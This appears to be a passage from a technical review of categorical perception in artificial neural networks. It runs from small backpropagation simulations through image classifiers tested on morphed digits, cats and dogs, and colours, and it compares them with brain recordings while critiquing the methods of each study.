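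The place code also has no continuum to stretch, because any two lines differ in exactly two inputs. Line 4 is as far from line 5 as line 1 is from line 8. Bringing lines 1 to 4 together therefore only groups them, and the boundary has no location along a continuum. The thermometer code does put the lines in order. Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1995), in *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets*, extended the test to 12 lines in three categories, partly to check that the effect was not limited to the ends of the series. The changes again appeared with all six codes and were larger near the two boundaries.

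Harnad and colleagues attribute this to how the network learns. Each correction pushes a hidden pattern away from the plane that divides the categories, and the push weakens roughly exponentially with distance from the plane. The cross-entropy penalty produces a similar push, proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the network gives to the correct category. The value of 1 − P is 0.5 at the boundary, 0.12 where the log odds are 2 and 0.02 where they are 4. Two neighbours on opposite sides of the boundary get strong pushes in opposite directions, so the gap between them widens most. This mechanism needs no noise, which may help explain why noiseless networks such as those of Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also stretch the space around the boundary.

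### How the starting point changes the result

Auto-association with the place code tends to drive the hidden patterns as far apart as possible. With three hidden units, eight lines can end up at the eight corners of a cube. If lines 1 to 4 share a face of the cube, the average distance is 1.14 within categories and 1.39 between them. If the categories alternate from corner to corner, the averages are 1.41 within and 1.18 between. The random starting weights determine which arrangement the network reaches, so the same lines and labels can have very different baselines.

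Tijsseling and Harnad repeated the simulations in *Warping Similarity Space in Category Learning by BackProp Nets* (1997) and found that the outcome depended largely on how the categories were arranged before training. Training mostly moved the categories further apart when a flat plane could already separate them widely, and mostly drew the members of each category closer together when the categories were thoroughly mixed. Intermediate arrangements produced both changes, and only these arrangements showed a reliable effect. Lines in the thermometer code always started in order and close together, so those networks mainly showed separation, which was strongest near the category boundary.

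The 1991 paper reported that networks "overshoot", producing more compression and separation than categorising required. Tijsseling and Harnad found no overshoot with the thermometer codes and doubted that a simple error-reducing procedure would cause it. Whether a network overshoots depends partly on how much warping counts as enough. The penalty keeps falling after the network classifies every line correctly, so the amount of warping depends partly on when the researcher stops training.

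Another simulation used 16 L-shapes that varied in the lengths of both arms. When the shapes were divided into four equal categories of similar shapes, the networks showed strong compression and separation. When the categories did not follow similarity, only 30.8 per cent of the networks learned them, and these showed only separation. Labels can evidently make a network's representation depart from the similarities in the input, but networks with so few hidden units often fail to make this change.

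More natural stimuli also produced a negative result. *Learned Categorical Perception Effects in Neural Networks* (Andrews, Livingston and Shabalala, 1998) used drawings of the genitals of day-old chicks, which people can learn to sort by sex. Ten networks with six hidden units first learned to reproduce twelve drawings, then to classify them as male or female. People who learn these categories show compression. The networks learned about as well as people did, but their representations of same-sex drawings moved no closer together. The report gives no result for opposite-sex pairs, which may have moved apart. Still, learning labels does not guarantee compression, even when it is measured with the same before-and-after comparison.

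### Moving the boundary and testing blended faces

In 1996, Goldstone, Steyvers and Larimer trained a network to categorize 28 curves, each slightly different from the one before, and varied the location of the category boundary. The network had 14 hidden units that each responded most strongly to one part of the series. The boundary lay between curves 10 and 11 in one condition and between curves 18 and 19 in the other. The distance between the hidden patterns for neighboring curves peaked at or near whichever boundary the network had learned, so uneven differences between the curves cannot explain the peak.

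This is better evidence of acquired warping than a comparison with auto-association alone, but the designers partly built the result into the learning rule. When a hidden unit contributed to a wrong answer, the rule made neighbouring units shift more quickly, so units gathered where mistakes were common. The simulation shows that this rule can produce categorical perception, but it provides less evidence about networks whose training does not deliberately concentrate units near errors.

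*Categorical Perception in Facial Emotion Classification* describes a group of small networks that learned six emotions from photographs and correctly classified 86 per cent of faces from people they had not seen before. The group showed categorical perception for some pairs of emotions when tested on series of morphs between two expressions. Padgett and Cottrell (1998), in *A Simple Neural Network Models Categorical Perception of Facial Expressions*, followed the human test more closely and compared a network with people on blended expressions. The network's labels changed sharply along each series, and it discriminated best at the boundary between the two labels. It also reproduced the pattern of people's reaction times.

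The people had seen realistic morphs, while the network received pixel averages of two photographs. The network sometimes labelled a blend "neutral", which people did not do, and Padgett and Cottrell attributed this to the averaging. If so, averaging could also have affected how well the network discriminated between blends in the middle of a series. Blends of two photographs showing the same emotion would help to test this.

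The match with human data also does not settle how people represent expressions. Dailey, Cottrell and colleagues trained a network to classify six emotions and found that it predicted the data behind two competing theories, that expressions fall into sharply bounded categories and that they lie in a continuous space. A classifier has graded activity in its hidden layers but outputs a single label, so a researcher can find support for either theory by choosing what to measure.

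### Varying how much the categories differ

The most systematic of these simulations is by Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*. They asked when category learning should change distances and when it should not. Each stimulus in their main simulation was a list of N features, each either −1 or 1, with N set to 10, 20, 50 or 100. A randomly chosen k of these features always had one set of values in category A and the opposite values in category B. The other N − k features were random. (An earlier simulation in the paper used images, but its text contradicts itself about whether the effect rose or fell with k.)

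The network first learned as a denoising autoencoder, which receives a corrupted version of each stimulus and has to restore the original. It then learned the two categories until it was right 99 per cent of the time. Each simulation used 1,500 examples, and the researchers ran five, with new categories and new starting weights each time. They scored the change in average Euclidean distance in the hidden layer:

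separation = D_AB(after) − D_AB(before)

compression = ½[D_A(after) + D_B(after) − D_A(before) − D_B(before)].

D_AB is the average distance between members of different categories, while D_A and D_B are the average distances within each category. The "before" distances are measured after the autoencoder phase, and the "after" distances are measured after category learning. A positive separation score means the categories moved apart, and a negative compression score means members of the same category moved closer together.

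Both changes generally grew as k fell. Before category training, an autoencoder with few hidden units has already learned to keep the directions in which the stimuli vary most, because these are the most useful for reconstructing them. The k relevant features always change together, so the stimuli have a variance of k along the direction that separates the categories and a variance of 1 along each irrelevant feature. If k is 40, the autoencoder will almost certainly preserve the category difference without any labels, so category training changes little. If k is 2, the variance along the category direction is only twice that along an irrelevant feature. Training then has to give the relevant features more weight, which separates the categories, and the irrelevant ones less weight, which compresses each category.

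At the lowest values of k, separation weakened again while compression became stronger. Thériault and colleagues attribute this to the loss of irrelevant dimensions, which shrinks all Euclidean distances, including those between categories. In an invented example with N = 50, the layer at first copies the features, and category training then multiplies each relevant feature by 5 and each irrelevant one by ½. Before training, the average squared distance is 2N + 2k between stimuli from different categories and 2(N − k) between stimuli from the same category. The table gives the square roots of the average squared distances, which are close to the average distances.

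| k | Between categories, before and after | Separation | Within categories, before and after | Compression | Between divided by within, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.5, 22.9 | +12.4 | 9.5, 4.7 | −4.7 | 1.1, 4.8 |
| 1 | 10.1, 11.2 | +1.1 | 9.9, 4.9 | −4.9 | 1.0, 2.3 |

With one relevant feature, the growth in that feature barely outweighs the shrinkage in the other 49, so the separation score is small. But the categories are more than twice as far apart as before, relative to distances within a category. The weak separation at low k is therefore partly a result of scoring absolute distances, and the ratio of between-category to within-category distance would have shown a clear gain.

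The case k = 1 is also the best evidence that the labels mattered. With several relevant features, the network could detect without labels that they change together. A single relevant feature is statistically like the irrelevant ones, so the network can learn to favour it only from the labels. Even with k = 1, the average distance between categories was slightly larger than the average distance within them before category training. The researchers made the relevant feature less prominent, so that the two distances started out equal, and found the same general pattern as k fell.

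The simulation shows that learning labels is enough to change distances when the earlier representation does not already favour the category. It does not show a stretch at the boundary. Within each category, all members have the same values on the relevant features, so no stimulus lies between the two categories. Multiplying a feature by 5 would increase these distances in the same way, and would stretch the middle of a category as much as the boundary. In Goldstone's experiment with squares, this would appear as a general improvement in judging brightness, without the extra improvement between levels 2 and 3.

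The choice of which activity to measure adds to the doubt. According to the text, the distances come from the hidden units' summed input, before the non-linear function, but the formulas use the symbol for the units' output. If the text is right, the measured layer is only a weighted sum of the features, which stretches any given direction equally everywhere, including at the boundary. One could look for a stretch at the boundary by moving the relevant features gradually from −1 to 1, holding the others fixed, and measuring the units' output at each step.

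### Learning or attention?

The networks described so far make lasting changes to their connections during training. In *A neural network model of how category learning alters perceptual similarity*, Rosedahl, Serre and Watanabe (2024) propose that category learning instead steers attention to particular feature values, which increases or reduces the response of neurons in the visual cortex tuned to them. If so, some of the warping should depend on where attention is directed. They cite earlier work in which categorical perception weakened when people attended to something else.

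In a test of this idea, ten people learned categories that follow a simple rule about individual features, and ten others learned categories that require combining several features. Attention to particular feature values helps with the first kind and hurts with the second. Before and after learning, everyone judged whether pairs of stimuli were the same or different. These judgements changed significantly more in the group with the simple rule. A network whose feedback connections adjust the strength of particular features showed the same pattern. The model was originally developed to explain a different effect in visual learning, so it is less likely to have been tailored to this result.

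Rosedahl and colleagues call this strong evidence that attention is the mechanism. That seems too confident for two groups of ten people. A simple rule is also easier to put into words, so the group that learned one could have compared silent labels more readily. The network shows that adjustable feedback can produce the pattern, but other mechanisms might produce it too.

### Is warping only a by-product?

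Harnad and colleagues call categorical perception a "natural side-effect" of how their networks learn. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal argue that it is useful because it helps a noisy classifier avoid mistakes. These views are largely compatible, because warping can arise as a side effect of learning and still help classification.

Categorisation does not always require warping. After auto-association with the thermometer code, a plane could already separate the hidden patterns of short and long lines, so a network could have learned the names by adjusting only its read-out. The speech networks with no hidden units had no hidden representation to warp. But where auto-association had mixed the categories together, solving the task required moving the patterns so that a simple read-out could separate them.

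Even unnecessary warping can help when there is noise. Suppose the patterns for lines 4 and 5 are 0.3 apart, with the dividing plane halfway between them, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 is added to every hidden unit. The network will misclassify each line about 16 per cent of the time. If training doubles the gap and the noise stays the same, the error rate falls to about 2 per cent. The networks of the 1990s were trained without noise, so protection against noise cannot be why their patterns moved apart, but the larger gap would have reduced errors from any noise added after training.

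## Image classifiers tested with morphed images

In the small simulations, the experimenters chose every feature of the stimuli. A network that learns from pictures has to find useful features among thousands of pixels, and nobody knows the true spacing of its stimuli in advance. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal looked for categorical perception in such networks in *Categorical perception: A groundwork for deep learning* (posted in December 2020 and published in 2022). They used handwritten digits, photographs of cats and dogs, and ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They made continua of morphed images for the digits and the animals, but for ImageNet they only compared distances within and between categories.

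### Handwritten digits

The digits came from MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels square. To morph one digit into another, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained an autoencoder on the training digits, moved in equal steps from the code of one test digit to the code of another, and turned each code back into an image. The images in between look like digits somebody might have written, whereas averaging the pixels of a 4 and a 9 would superimpose the two digits.

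Their first network had two hidden layers of 256 units and learned to classify all ten digits. They tested it on a 16-image continuum from a 4 to a 9, two digits that classifiers often confuse. Before training, the cosine distance between neighbouring images was nearly constant along the continuum. After training, the distance peaked clearly where the network's answer changed from 4 to 9. The second hidden layer was more categorical than the first.

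The untrained network received the same 16 images, so uneven steps between the images cannot explain why the two curves differ. But the paper plots both curves on the same scale, which can make a peak in the smaller curve hard to see. In a hypothetical case, untrained distances that doubled from 0.001 at the ends to 0.002 at the category boundary would still look flat next to trained distances that rose from 0.01 to 0.06. Dividing each curve by its own average would show how much of the peak came from training.

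A single continuum is weak evidence, so they built many more. They took the first 100 test images of each digit and paired the first 4 with the first 9, the second 4 with the second 9, and so on for every combination of digits. They made a 50-image continuum for each of the resulting 4,500 pairs. They kept a continuum only if the network gave the two end digits a combined probability above 0.95 at every step, and if the boundary wasn't too close to either end. This left 1,650 continua, or 37 per cent. They then shifted the curves to line up the points where the two digits were equally likely, and averaged them. In a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, the average distance peaked at the boundary in every layer, and the peak was more pronounced in each successive layer.

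### Effects of choosing and aligning the continua

The rule about combined probability is sensible because a continuum that turns into a 7 on its way from 4 to 9 crosses two boundaries, which would make its curve hard to interpret. But the rule also favours continua on which the network changes its answer abruptly, because a third digit is most likely to become the network's answer when the first two are about equally probable.

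Suppose the softmax gives a third digit a constant weight of 0.3. If the weights of the 4 and the 9 change smoothly and both equal 1 on some image, the third digit's probability on that image is 13 per cent, and the rule rejects the continuum. If they instead jump from 7.4 and 0.14 on one image to 0.14 and 7.4 on the next, the third digit's probability never exceeds 4 per cent, and the continuum passes. Abrupt changes are therefore likely to be over-represented among the 1,650. The rule also removes many pairs of dissimilar digits, so the average describes digits that the network treats as neighbours.

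A more serious problem for the claim about depth is that lining up curves where the output crosses 50 per cent can create a false peak, because the output is more likely to cross during a large change. The last hidden layer feeds the output directly, so random unevenness in its steps would produce a false peak there, even if there were none in the first layer. In the earlier example, with steps of length 1 and 3, the false peak was 25 per cent above the average. Cosine distance grows roughly with the square of the step, which would raise the peak to 40 per cent. Some of the increase with depth could therefore come from lining up the curves by the network's own output.

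The paper plots pixel distances for its example continua, which helps to identify unevenness in the images but would not reveal unevenness that arises inside the network. A better check would be to train a second network from different random weights and align the first network's curves on the second network's boundary. The peak should remain if it comes from the boundary between the digits, and shrink if it comes from accidental jumps in one network.

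The single 4-to-9 continuum involved no averaging or alignment, so neither problem affects it. Later experiments repeated that test with more networks and a better measure.

### Measuring Fisher information directly

The 2022 work used cosine distance as a stand-in for F_code, which measures how sensitive a layer's noisy activity is to the stimulus. In their 2023 workshop paper, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal calculated F_code directly on a continuum of 31 images from a 4 to a 9. They trained ten networks, each with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, and added noise to the last hidden layer. The noise had a variance proportional to each unit's activity, as in their simulation with three Gaussian categories. After training, F_code averaged over the ten networks was greatest around the boundary between the two digits.

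Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's 2025 paper reports the same result, along with a similar peak in F_code on a continuum from a 1 to a 7. They found the peak again on both continua in a network with four hidden layers. They also plotted the average responses of 20 units along each continuum. Many units' responses changed smoothly, some units never became active, and the steepest changes occurred roughly where the network switched from one digit to the other. The peak in F_code therefore comes from many units changing quickly in the same region.

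This noise is part of the network, so the measurement doesn't depend on noise a researcher assumed afterwards. The type of noise still affects the result, because a unit with a given slope contributes ten times as much to F_code when its activity is 0.1 as when it is 1. If many units that respond to 9s switch on near the boundary, they will raise F_code there more than they would if all units had equal noise.

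The 2025 paper describes the curves for cosine distance and F_code as nearly identical up to an overall scale factor, after fitting a linear transformation of one to the other. If the fit could add a constant as well as change the scale, it could hide a difference in the relative height of the peaks. For example, such a fit would match the values 1, 5 and 1 exactly to 3, 5 and 3, although the first peak is five times as high as the values beside it and the second is less than twice as high. The comparison is therefore good evidence that cosine distance shows where a peak lies, but weaker evidence that it shows how large the peak is. It also covers only the last hidden layer of digit networks with one type of noise, so it doesn't establish that cosine distance works as well in the early layers of a network for photographs.

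Neither paper estimates F_cat for the digits, and the workshop paper lists finding a way to do so as an open problem. The experiments show that sensitivity peaks near the network's own boundary, but not whether it rises and falls with the true probabilities of the digits, as the theory of optimal classification predicts.

### A loop of cats and dogs

Unlike the digit experiments, the animal experiment includes a continuum that stays inside one category. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained convolutional networks on a public collection of 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. In a convolutional network, each unit responds to a small patch of the previous layer, and the same weights apply at every position. Each network had three blocks of two convolutional layers, and its last hidden layer averaged each feature over the whole image. Ten networks, started from different random weights, averaged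 about 95 per cent correct on test photographs.

The morphs came from a generative adversarial network, an image generator trained against a second network that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator was trained on ImageNet, not the cat and dog collection. Each continuum was a loop that started at a dog, changed into a cat, then a second cat, then a second dog, and finally back into the first dog. Each of the four stretches had 8 images including both ends, so the loop contained 28 different images. One loop showed close-ups of faces and the other whole bodies.

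The loop makes the comparison fairer because each animal is an endpoint of one stretch between categories and one within a category, so an odd picture of one dog would affect both kinds of stretch.

In the early convolutional layers, the distance between neighbouring images followed pixel changes. It was largest where a tongue appeared and had no clear peak between cats and dogs. The last convolutional layers had a clear peak at each change of category but still registered differences between two cats or two dogs. In the last hidden layer, the distance was large almost exclusively where the animal changed between cat and dog, and the tongue had little effect.

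The tongue makes this result more convincing because it produced the largest change in the input where the category stayed the same, and the last layer responded only weakly. A network that simply copied or amplified the pixel differences would have responded strongly there. The stretches within a category also show that being halfway between two generated animals is not enough to produce a peak.

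Morphs within a category do not fully match morphs between categories. An animal halfway between two breeds of dog could exist, and the training photographs may include some, but an animal halfway between a dog and a cat could not exist. A network that responded strongly to impossible animals would therefore produce peaks in the same places as a network that stretched the category boundary.

The number of images is also small. The error bars show variation across ten networks, but all ten were tested on the same two loops, which contain only four changes between cat and dog. The results are therefore good evidence about how such networks treat these images, but only moderate evidence about how they treat images of cats and dogs in general.

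### Labels, features and overlap

The untrained networks rule out the images and the network's structure as the whole cause of the peak, and the loops make it unlikely that every morph would produce one. The main remaining possibility is that the peak comes from features the networks learned to detect, such as muzzles and ears, which differ more between a dog and a cat than between two dogs. The networks might have learned some of these features even from different labels.

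Digits offer a practical way to test this, because they can be grouped in different ways without splitting any one digit between categories. One set of networks could learn to separate odd digits from even ones, and another to separate 0–4 from 5–9. A continuum from a 1 to a 7 crosses a category boundary only for the second set, and a continuum from a 2 to a 3 crosses one only for the first. If the labels cause the stretch, each set should stretch the continuum that crosses its boundary more than the other set does. If learning to detect strokes is enough, the two sets should stretch each continuum about equally.

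The theory of optimal classification also does not fully apply to these experiments, because it assumes overlapping categories and makes no direct prediction about images that never occur in training, such as the morphs. Handwritten 4s and 9s overlap a little, but photographs of cats and dogs hardly do. A network's 5 per cent error rate on those photographs does not mean that the animals in them are ambiguous.

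Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal say that the 2022 experiments support their predictions well. The location of the peaks agrees with their theory but also with other explanations of boundary stretching, so a peak in a cat–dog continuum doesn't favour any one of them. One alternative is that training pushes stimuli on either side of a boundary in opposite directions. Another is the magnification that Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found in networks without overlapping categories.

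A researcher could make the image experiments match the theory more closely by adding morphs to the training set and choosing their labels at random with known probabilities. An image 30 per cent of the way from 4 to 9 might be labelled 9 in 30 per cent of its appearances when training one network, and in 5 per cent when training another. The researcher would then know F_cat along the continuum, and F_code should broaden or narrow with it.

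### How category structure grows with depth

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal described whole layers with their categoricality index, which measures how well distances within categories separate from distances between categories. They first applied it to two digit classifiers, using ten trained copies of each. One classifier had three dense layers of 1,024 units, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer. The other had four convolutional layers, two pooling layers that shrink the image, and a dense layer of 128 units.

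After training, every layer of the dense network scored higher than its untrained counterpart, and the score rose with depth. In the convolutional network, the first layer scored no higher than the same layer with random weights, and the final dense layer scored highest. Even the first layer of the dense network scored higher than the convolutional layers.

They then tested VGG16, an image classifier from 2014 with 16 layers of weights. With random weights, its index was about the same in every layer. After training on ImageNet, the index was still close to the random network's in the first convolutional layers, somewhat higher in the middle ones, much higher in the last ones, and highest in the final two dense layers.

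Some rise in category structure is almost bound to occur between the pixels and the output, because only the output is arranged by category. The useful finding is that this structure builds up over many layers rather than appearing all at once in the last hidden layer, and that the earliest layers of VGG16 acquire almost none of it. The theory does not predict how quickly it should build up.

Convolutional layers may also score low because they record where each feature lies as well as which features are present. A cat on the left of a photograph and the same cat on the right therefore produce different activity patterns, which increases distances within the category even if the layer detects cats well. Averaging each feature over the image before computing the index would show how much of the gap between convolutional and dense layers comes from position.

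The VGG16 result also concerns clustering, not boundaries. The 1,000 between-category pairs were drawn at random from 1,000 categories, so most show things as unlike as a dog and a lorry. The index therefore gives little information about the space between two similar breeds. Evidence for stretching comes from the digit and cat–dog continua. The VGG16 experiment shows that category structure also grows with depth in a much larger network.

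Replications on newer kinds of image network appear scarce. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) examined a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and represents each patch using information from the others. After further training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the classes became easier to separate with a flat plane from layer to layer. This agrees with the rise in VGG16, but a layer can separate classes perfectly without stretching the space at their boundary, and the experiment did not use a continuum of morphed images.

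*Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features* (2025) combines a study of people with a network model. The researchers extended the autoencoder approach of Thériault and colleagues, using seven convolutional layers to encode each image, seven to reconstruct it and one to name its category. They trained the network only on the easiest version of the task and deliberately overfitted it, letting it memorise a small set of images. They describe the method as preliminary. It can illustrate how category learning affects the network's encoding of those images, but it can't show whether the effect carries over to new ones. Cacioli looked for categorical perception in language models.

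The effect of depth in the 2022 digit networks is also uncertain because the dense network had more dropout in its deeper layers, and dropout could itself have made those layers more categorical.

### Dropout

Dropout is a common way to stop a network from memorising its training examples. At each training step, it sets the activity of randomly chosen units to zero, so the network has to produce the correct output without them. A variant multiplies each unit's activity by a random number drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

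Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal retrained the digit networks without dropout. The categoricality index still rose with depth, so the rise does not require dropout, though it was slightly steeper with either form of dropout. Mehrer and colleagues had also found that stronger dropout made layers more categorical.

This control is also relevant to the central theory, in which a layer stretches boundaries to protect the answer from the layer's own noise. Removing the noise only slightly weakened the separation of the categories, so noise evidently isn't the main reason these networks separated the digits. However, the control measured the index rather than distances along a continuum, so noise might still matter more for the stretch at the boundary.

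The paper then proposes an explanation for why dropout helps, building on a 2015 suggestion by Bouthillier and colleagues that dropout works by creating new training examples. These examples are reconstructed inputs like those in the small simulations of 2022. Bouthillier and colleagues trained a noiseless network on these reconstructed inputs, and it performed about as well as one trained with dropout.

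Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal add that the reconstructed inputs depend on how the layer spaces its stimuli. Suppose a layer's activity changes by 1 for each unit of change in the stimulus near a boundary, but by only 0.1 deep inside a category. Disturbing the activity by 0.05 is then equivalent to moving the stimulus by 0.05 near the boundary and by 0.5 inside the category. The network therefore trains on widely varied examples deep inside a category, where the label stays correct, and on only slightly varied ones near the boundary, where a larger change might make the label wrong. Noise added directly to the image doesn't adjust in this way, so it may be too weak inside a category and too strong at the boundary.

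If this is right, a layer should tolerate more noise once it has compressed its categories, so the best dropout rate should be higher in deeper layers and later in training. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal tested the prediction about depth on CIFAR-10, using a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units and dropout after the input and after each hidden layer. They varied the rate at one of these places from 0 to 0.7 and held the other two at 0.2, with ten networks for each setting. Silencing 70 per cent of the input badly reduced accuracy, while silencing the same share of the last hidden layer did little harm. The best rate was higher for the first hidden layer than for the input, and highest for the second.

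The result fits the prediction, but other things besides compression also change with depth. Silencing part of the input destroys information that no later layer can recover. A hidden layer of 1,024 units can hold several copies of the same information, so silencing some of its units matters less. The paper infers from depth that the last layer was more categorical. A more direct test would check whether networks with more compressed last layers tolerate more noise when the width of those layers is held constant. The accuracy figures are also averages of the ten best test results from 1,000 passes through the training data, which makes them somewhat optimistic for every setting.

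For their other predictions, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal rely on other people's practice and results. For dropout, a standard textbook recommends keeping 80 per cent of input units and 50 per cent of hidden ones. In 2014, Srivastava and colleagues kept 90 per cent of units at the input, 75 per cent in the next two layers and 50 per cent in the last three. Convolutional layers near the input usually receive little or no dropout. In 2017, Morerio and colleagues found that increasing dropout during training worked better than keeping it constant or reducing it. Srivastava and colleagues also found that dropout hurts when there are very few training examples, helps when there are more, and becomes unnecessary when there are very many. On Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's account, it hurts with very few examples because the network hasn't yet learned the structure that makes noise safe.

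These results are consistent with the account, but none of the experiments measured whether the noise worked by following the geometry of the categories. The authors present the last step as speculation: compression lets a layer tolerate more noise, the noise improves learning, and better learning compresses the categories further. The CIFAR-10 experiment supports the claim that deeper layers tolerate more dropout, and the digit experiment shows that dropout slightly increases category structure, but no experiment in this work tested the full cycle.

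### Recordings from brains

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal compare the rise in categoricality with depth to recordings from animals and people. The closest parallel is a 2003 study by Freedman and colleagues, who recorded neurons in the inferior temporal cortex and prefrontal cortex of monkeys as they sorted images. Visual signals pass through the inferior temporal cortex on their way to the prefrontal cortex. The researchers compared each neuron's responses to pairs of images from the same category and from different categories, much as the categoricality index does for a layer. Neurons in both areas distinguished the categories, and those in the prefrontal cortex did so more strongly.

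Part of that difference came from looking at neurons one at a time. In 2008 the same group analysed many neurons together and found more category information in the inferior temporal cortex than they had found by analysing neurons singly. Another study that year, of monkeys and people, found category structure in the inferior temporal cortex but not in the early visual cortex. This resembles the order of layers in VGG16, but the finding is mostly about grouping, so it has the same limitation as the VGG16 result.

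The evidence for speech comes closer to a test of warping because the researchers used continua. In 2010, Chang and colleagues recorded from the surface of people's brains as they listened to synthetic syllables running from /ba/ through /da/ to /ga/, the same kind of series as in the Haskins experiment. *Representational geometry* describes how activity in the posterior superior temporal gyrus, an area involved in hearing speech, formed clusters that matched the phonemes even though the acoustic steps were equal. *A dimension reduction technique applied to regression* reports that these categories appeared about 110 milliseconds after the sound began.

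In 2013, Bidelman and colleagues used scalp electrodes to measure brain responses to a vowel continuum. Activity in the brainstem changed gradually with the sound, while later activity in the cortex followed the vowel categories. This is the brain result most like the cat–dog experiment, where early layers followed the pixels and late layers followed the animal category.

*Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks* notes that studies have produced conflicting results about what the brain represents at around 100 milliseconds. In one study, responses tracked voice onset time continuously, while Chang and colleagues found the strongest categories between 110 and 150 milliseconds. The two studies used different consonant contrasts and recording methods, so their results may both be correct.

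*Duplex perception reveals brainstem auditory representations are modulated by listeners’ ongoing percept* found that brainstem responses reflected which speech sound listeners reported hearing. It suggests that category structure may appear before the signal reaches the cortex, and that the cortex may also send category information back to the brainstem. Because of this possible feedback, finding category structure at an early stage in a brain doesn't show that the stage produced it. The image classifiers have no such feedback, so activity in an early layer cannot depend on the network's eventual answer.

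Two studies of monkeys address the category boundary. Koida and Komatsu (2007) studied colour-selective neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, and Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal read the 2007 results as showing that the brain devotes more neural resources to the boundary between colour categories. Okazawa and colleagues (2021) recorded from the parietal cortex during perceptual decisions and found that the activity of a group of neurons changed quickly where the stimulus was ambiguous and slowly where it was clear.

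The Okazawa result matches the predicted shape more closely than any finding about clusters does. But it comes from an area involved in making decisions, so it may correspond to a network's late layers, or even its output, where stretching is hard to avoid. The parallel with hidden layers would be stronger if a sensory area showed stretching that appeared only after the animal learned the categories and that moved when the experimenters moved the boundary.

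## Networks tested on categories they were not trained to name: colours, facial expressions and speech sounds

The image classifiers in the previous section had learned the categories that researchers later tested. A network trained only to name objects receives no colour labels, so if it stretches the representational space between blue and green, such labels cannot be the cause. The distinction may have helped the network name objects, colours between blue and green may have been rare in the training images, or some object labels may correlate with particular colours. Alternatively, the researchers' method may have produced the boundary.

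The theory of optimal classification still makes predictions about categories a network was not trained to name. If x is the hue of an object and y is its name, F_cat is large wherever a small change in hue greatly changes how likely each object is. A network trained to tell lemons from limes should therefore be sensitive to hue somewhere between yellow and green. But morphing one person's face from a smile to a frown doesn't change who the person is, so F_cat for identity is zero along the morph, and a network trained only to name people gains nothing from being sensitive to that change.

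### Colour boundaries in an object classifier

Researchers have long disputed whether colour categories come from language. Infants who cannot yet speak pay more attention to a colour change that crosses a category boundary than to one within a category, but colour terms differ between languages, and children take a long time to learn them. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2022) looked for colour categories in ResNet-18, an 18-layer network that had been trained to name the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet but had not been taught any colour words.

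They replaced its output layer with a new readout, kept all the other weights fixed, and trained the readout to sort images of the word "color" on a grey background into four to nine classes by the word's hue. The hues for each class came from one narrow band, and the bands together covered only a fifth of the hue circle. The researchers then tested the readout on 100 hues around the whole circle and recorded where its classification changed. They repeated this with the bands in 150 slightly different positions for each number of classes, which made 900 readouts.

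Any readout has to put its boundaries somewhere, so a more informative test is whether they move when the training bands move. Suppose a layer places hues 1 to 10 along a line at equal distances, and the readout puts the boundary halfway between the activities for two training hues. Training on hues 2 and 6 puts the boundary at hue 4, and training on 3 and 7 moves it to hue 5. If the gap between hues 4 and 5 is instead ten times as long as the others, both boundaries fall inside that gap. If it is only twice as long, the boundary stays inside it for just two neighbouring positions of the training hues. Stable boundaries are therefore indirect evidence that the layer stretches the distance between the hues on either side, and boundaries that stay put over a wide range of training hues suggest a large stretch.

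The boundaries from the 900 readouts clustered at about seven points on the hue circle. To test their stability, de Vries and colleagues took pairs of readouts trained on different bands and measured how far they had to shift one set of answers around the circle to match the other, with smaller shifts indicating more stable boundaries. The results for seven classes overlapped by 74 per cent with those from a network trained from scratch on the seven colour categories, and by 48 per cent with those from a simulation in which the boundaries moved with the bands. They differed significantly from both. The two percentages would be easier to interpret alongside the overlap between these two comparison results.

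Partly stable boundaries are also weaker evidence of categories than they seem. In *Swiping colors in virtual reality*, people's boundaries were partly stable even among greens, which share a colour name.

A further experiment came closer to the definition of categorical perception. De Vries and colleagues placed seven boundaries at random, then trained a readout to give the same name to the two narrow bands of hue just inside the ends of each supposed category. This should be hard if a real category boundary runs between the two bands. They stopped training after three passes through the images and scored the readout's accuracy. They did this for 100 sets of boundaries, then kept and recombined the best sets for about 40 generations. Twelve runs of this search arrived at nearly the same boundaries as the first experiment, except between green and turquoise, where the first experiment had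 also found no sharp peak. The search measures how quickly a readout learns to group colours. That probably depends on the distances between the colours, which the researchers did not report.

The colour boundaries also mattered when the readouts could use shape. The researchers trained readouts to name 14 kinds of drawing. Each kind was filled with colours from one narrow band, and there were two kinds in each colour category. When the researchers recoloured the drawings, accuracy stayed high if the new colour was in the same category and usually fell steeply if it wasn't. The readouts apparently used colour to separate drawings from different colour categories and shape to separate drawings within one.

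Finally, ten people, including two of the paper's authors, matched colours to the most similar of seven choices whose hues changed from trial to trial. Their category boundaries broadly agreed with the network's. Both had narrow categories between red and yellow and a broad green category, and both had some boundaries that were much more stable than others. Matching is closer to identification than to discrimination, so this agreement is evidence about where the categories lie, but little evidence about whether people or the network discriminate colours better at the boundaries.

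### The network or the colour space?

In the reviews published with *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, one reviewer worried that the categories might already be present in the colour space, and pointed out that the search for boundaries fixes the number of boundaries in advance. The researchers answered that if the number were left free, the search would settle on the minimum, because a readout with a single category is always right. Another reviewer objected that every test retrains the last layer and asked for more direct evidence. A third asked whether object labels are themselves part of language, which is a fair question because the network's 1,000 categories include the orange and the lemon.

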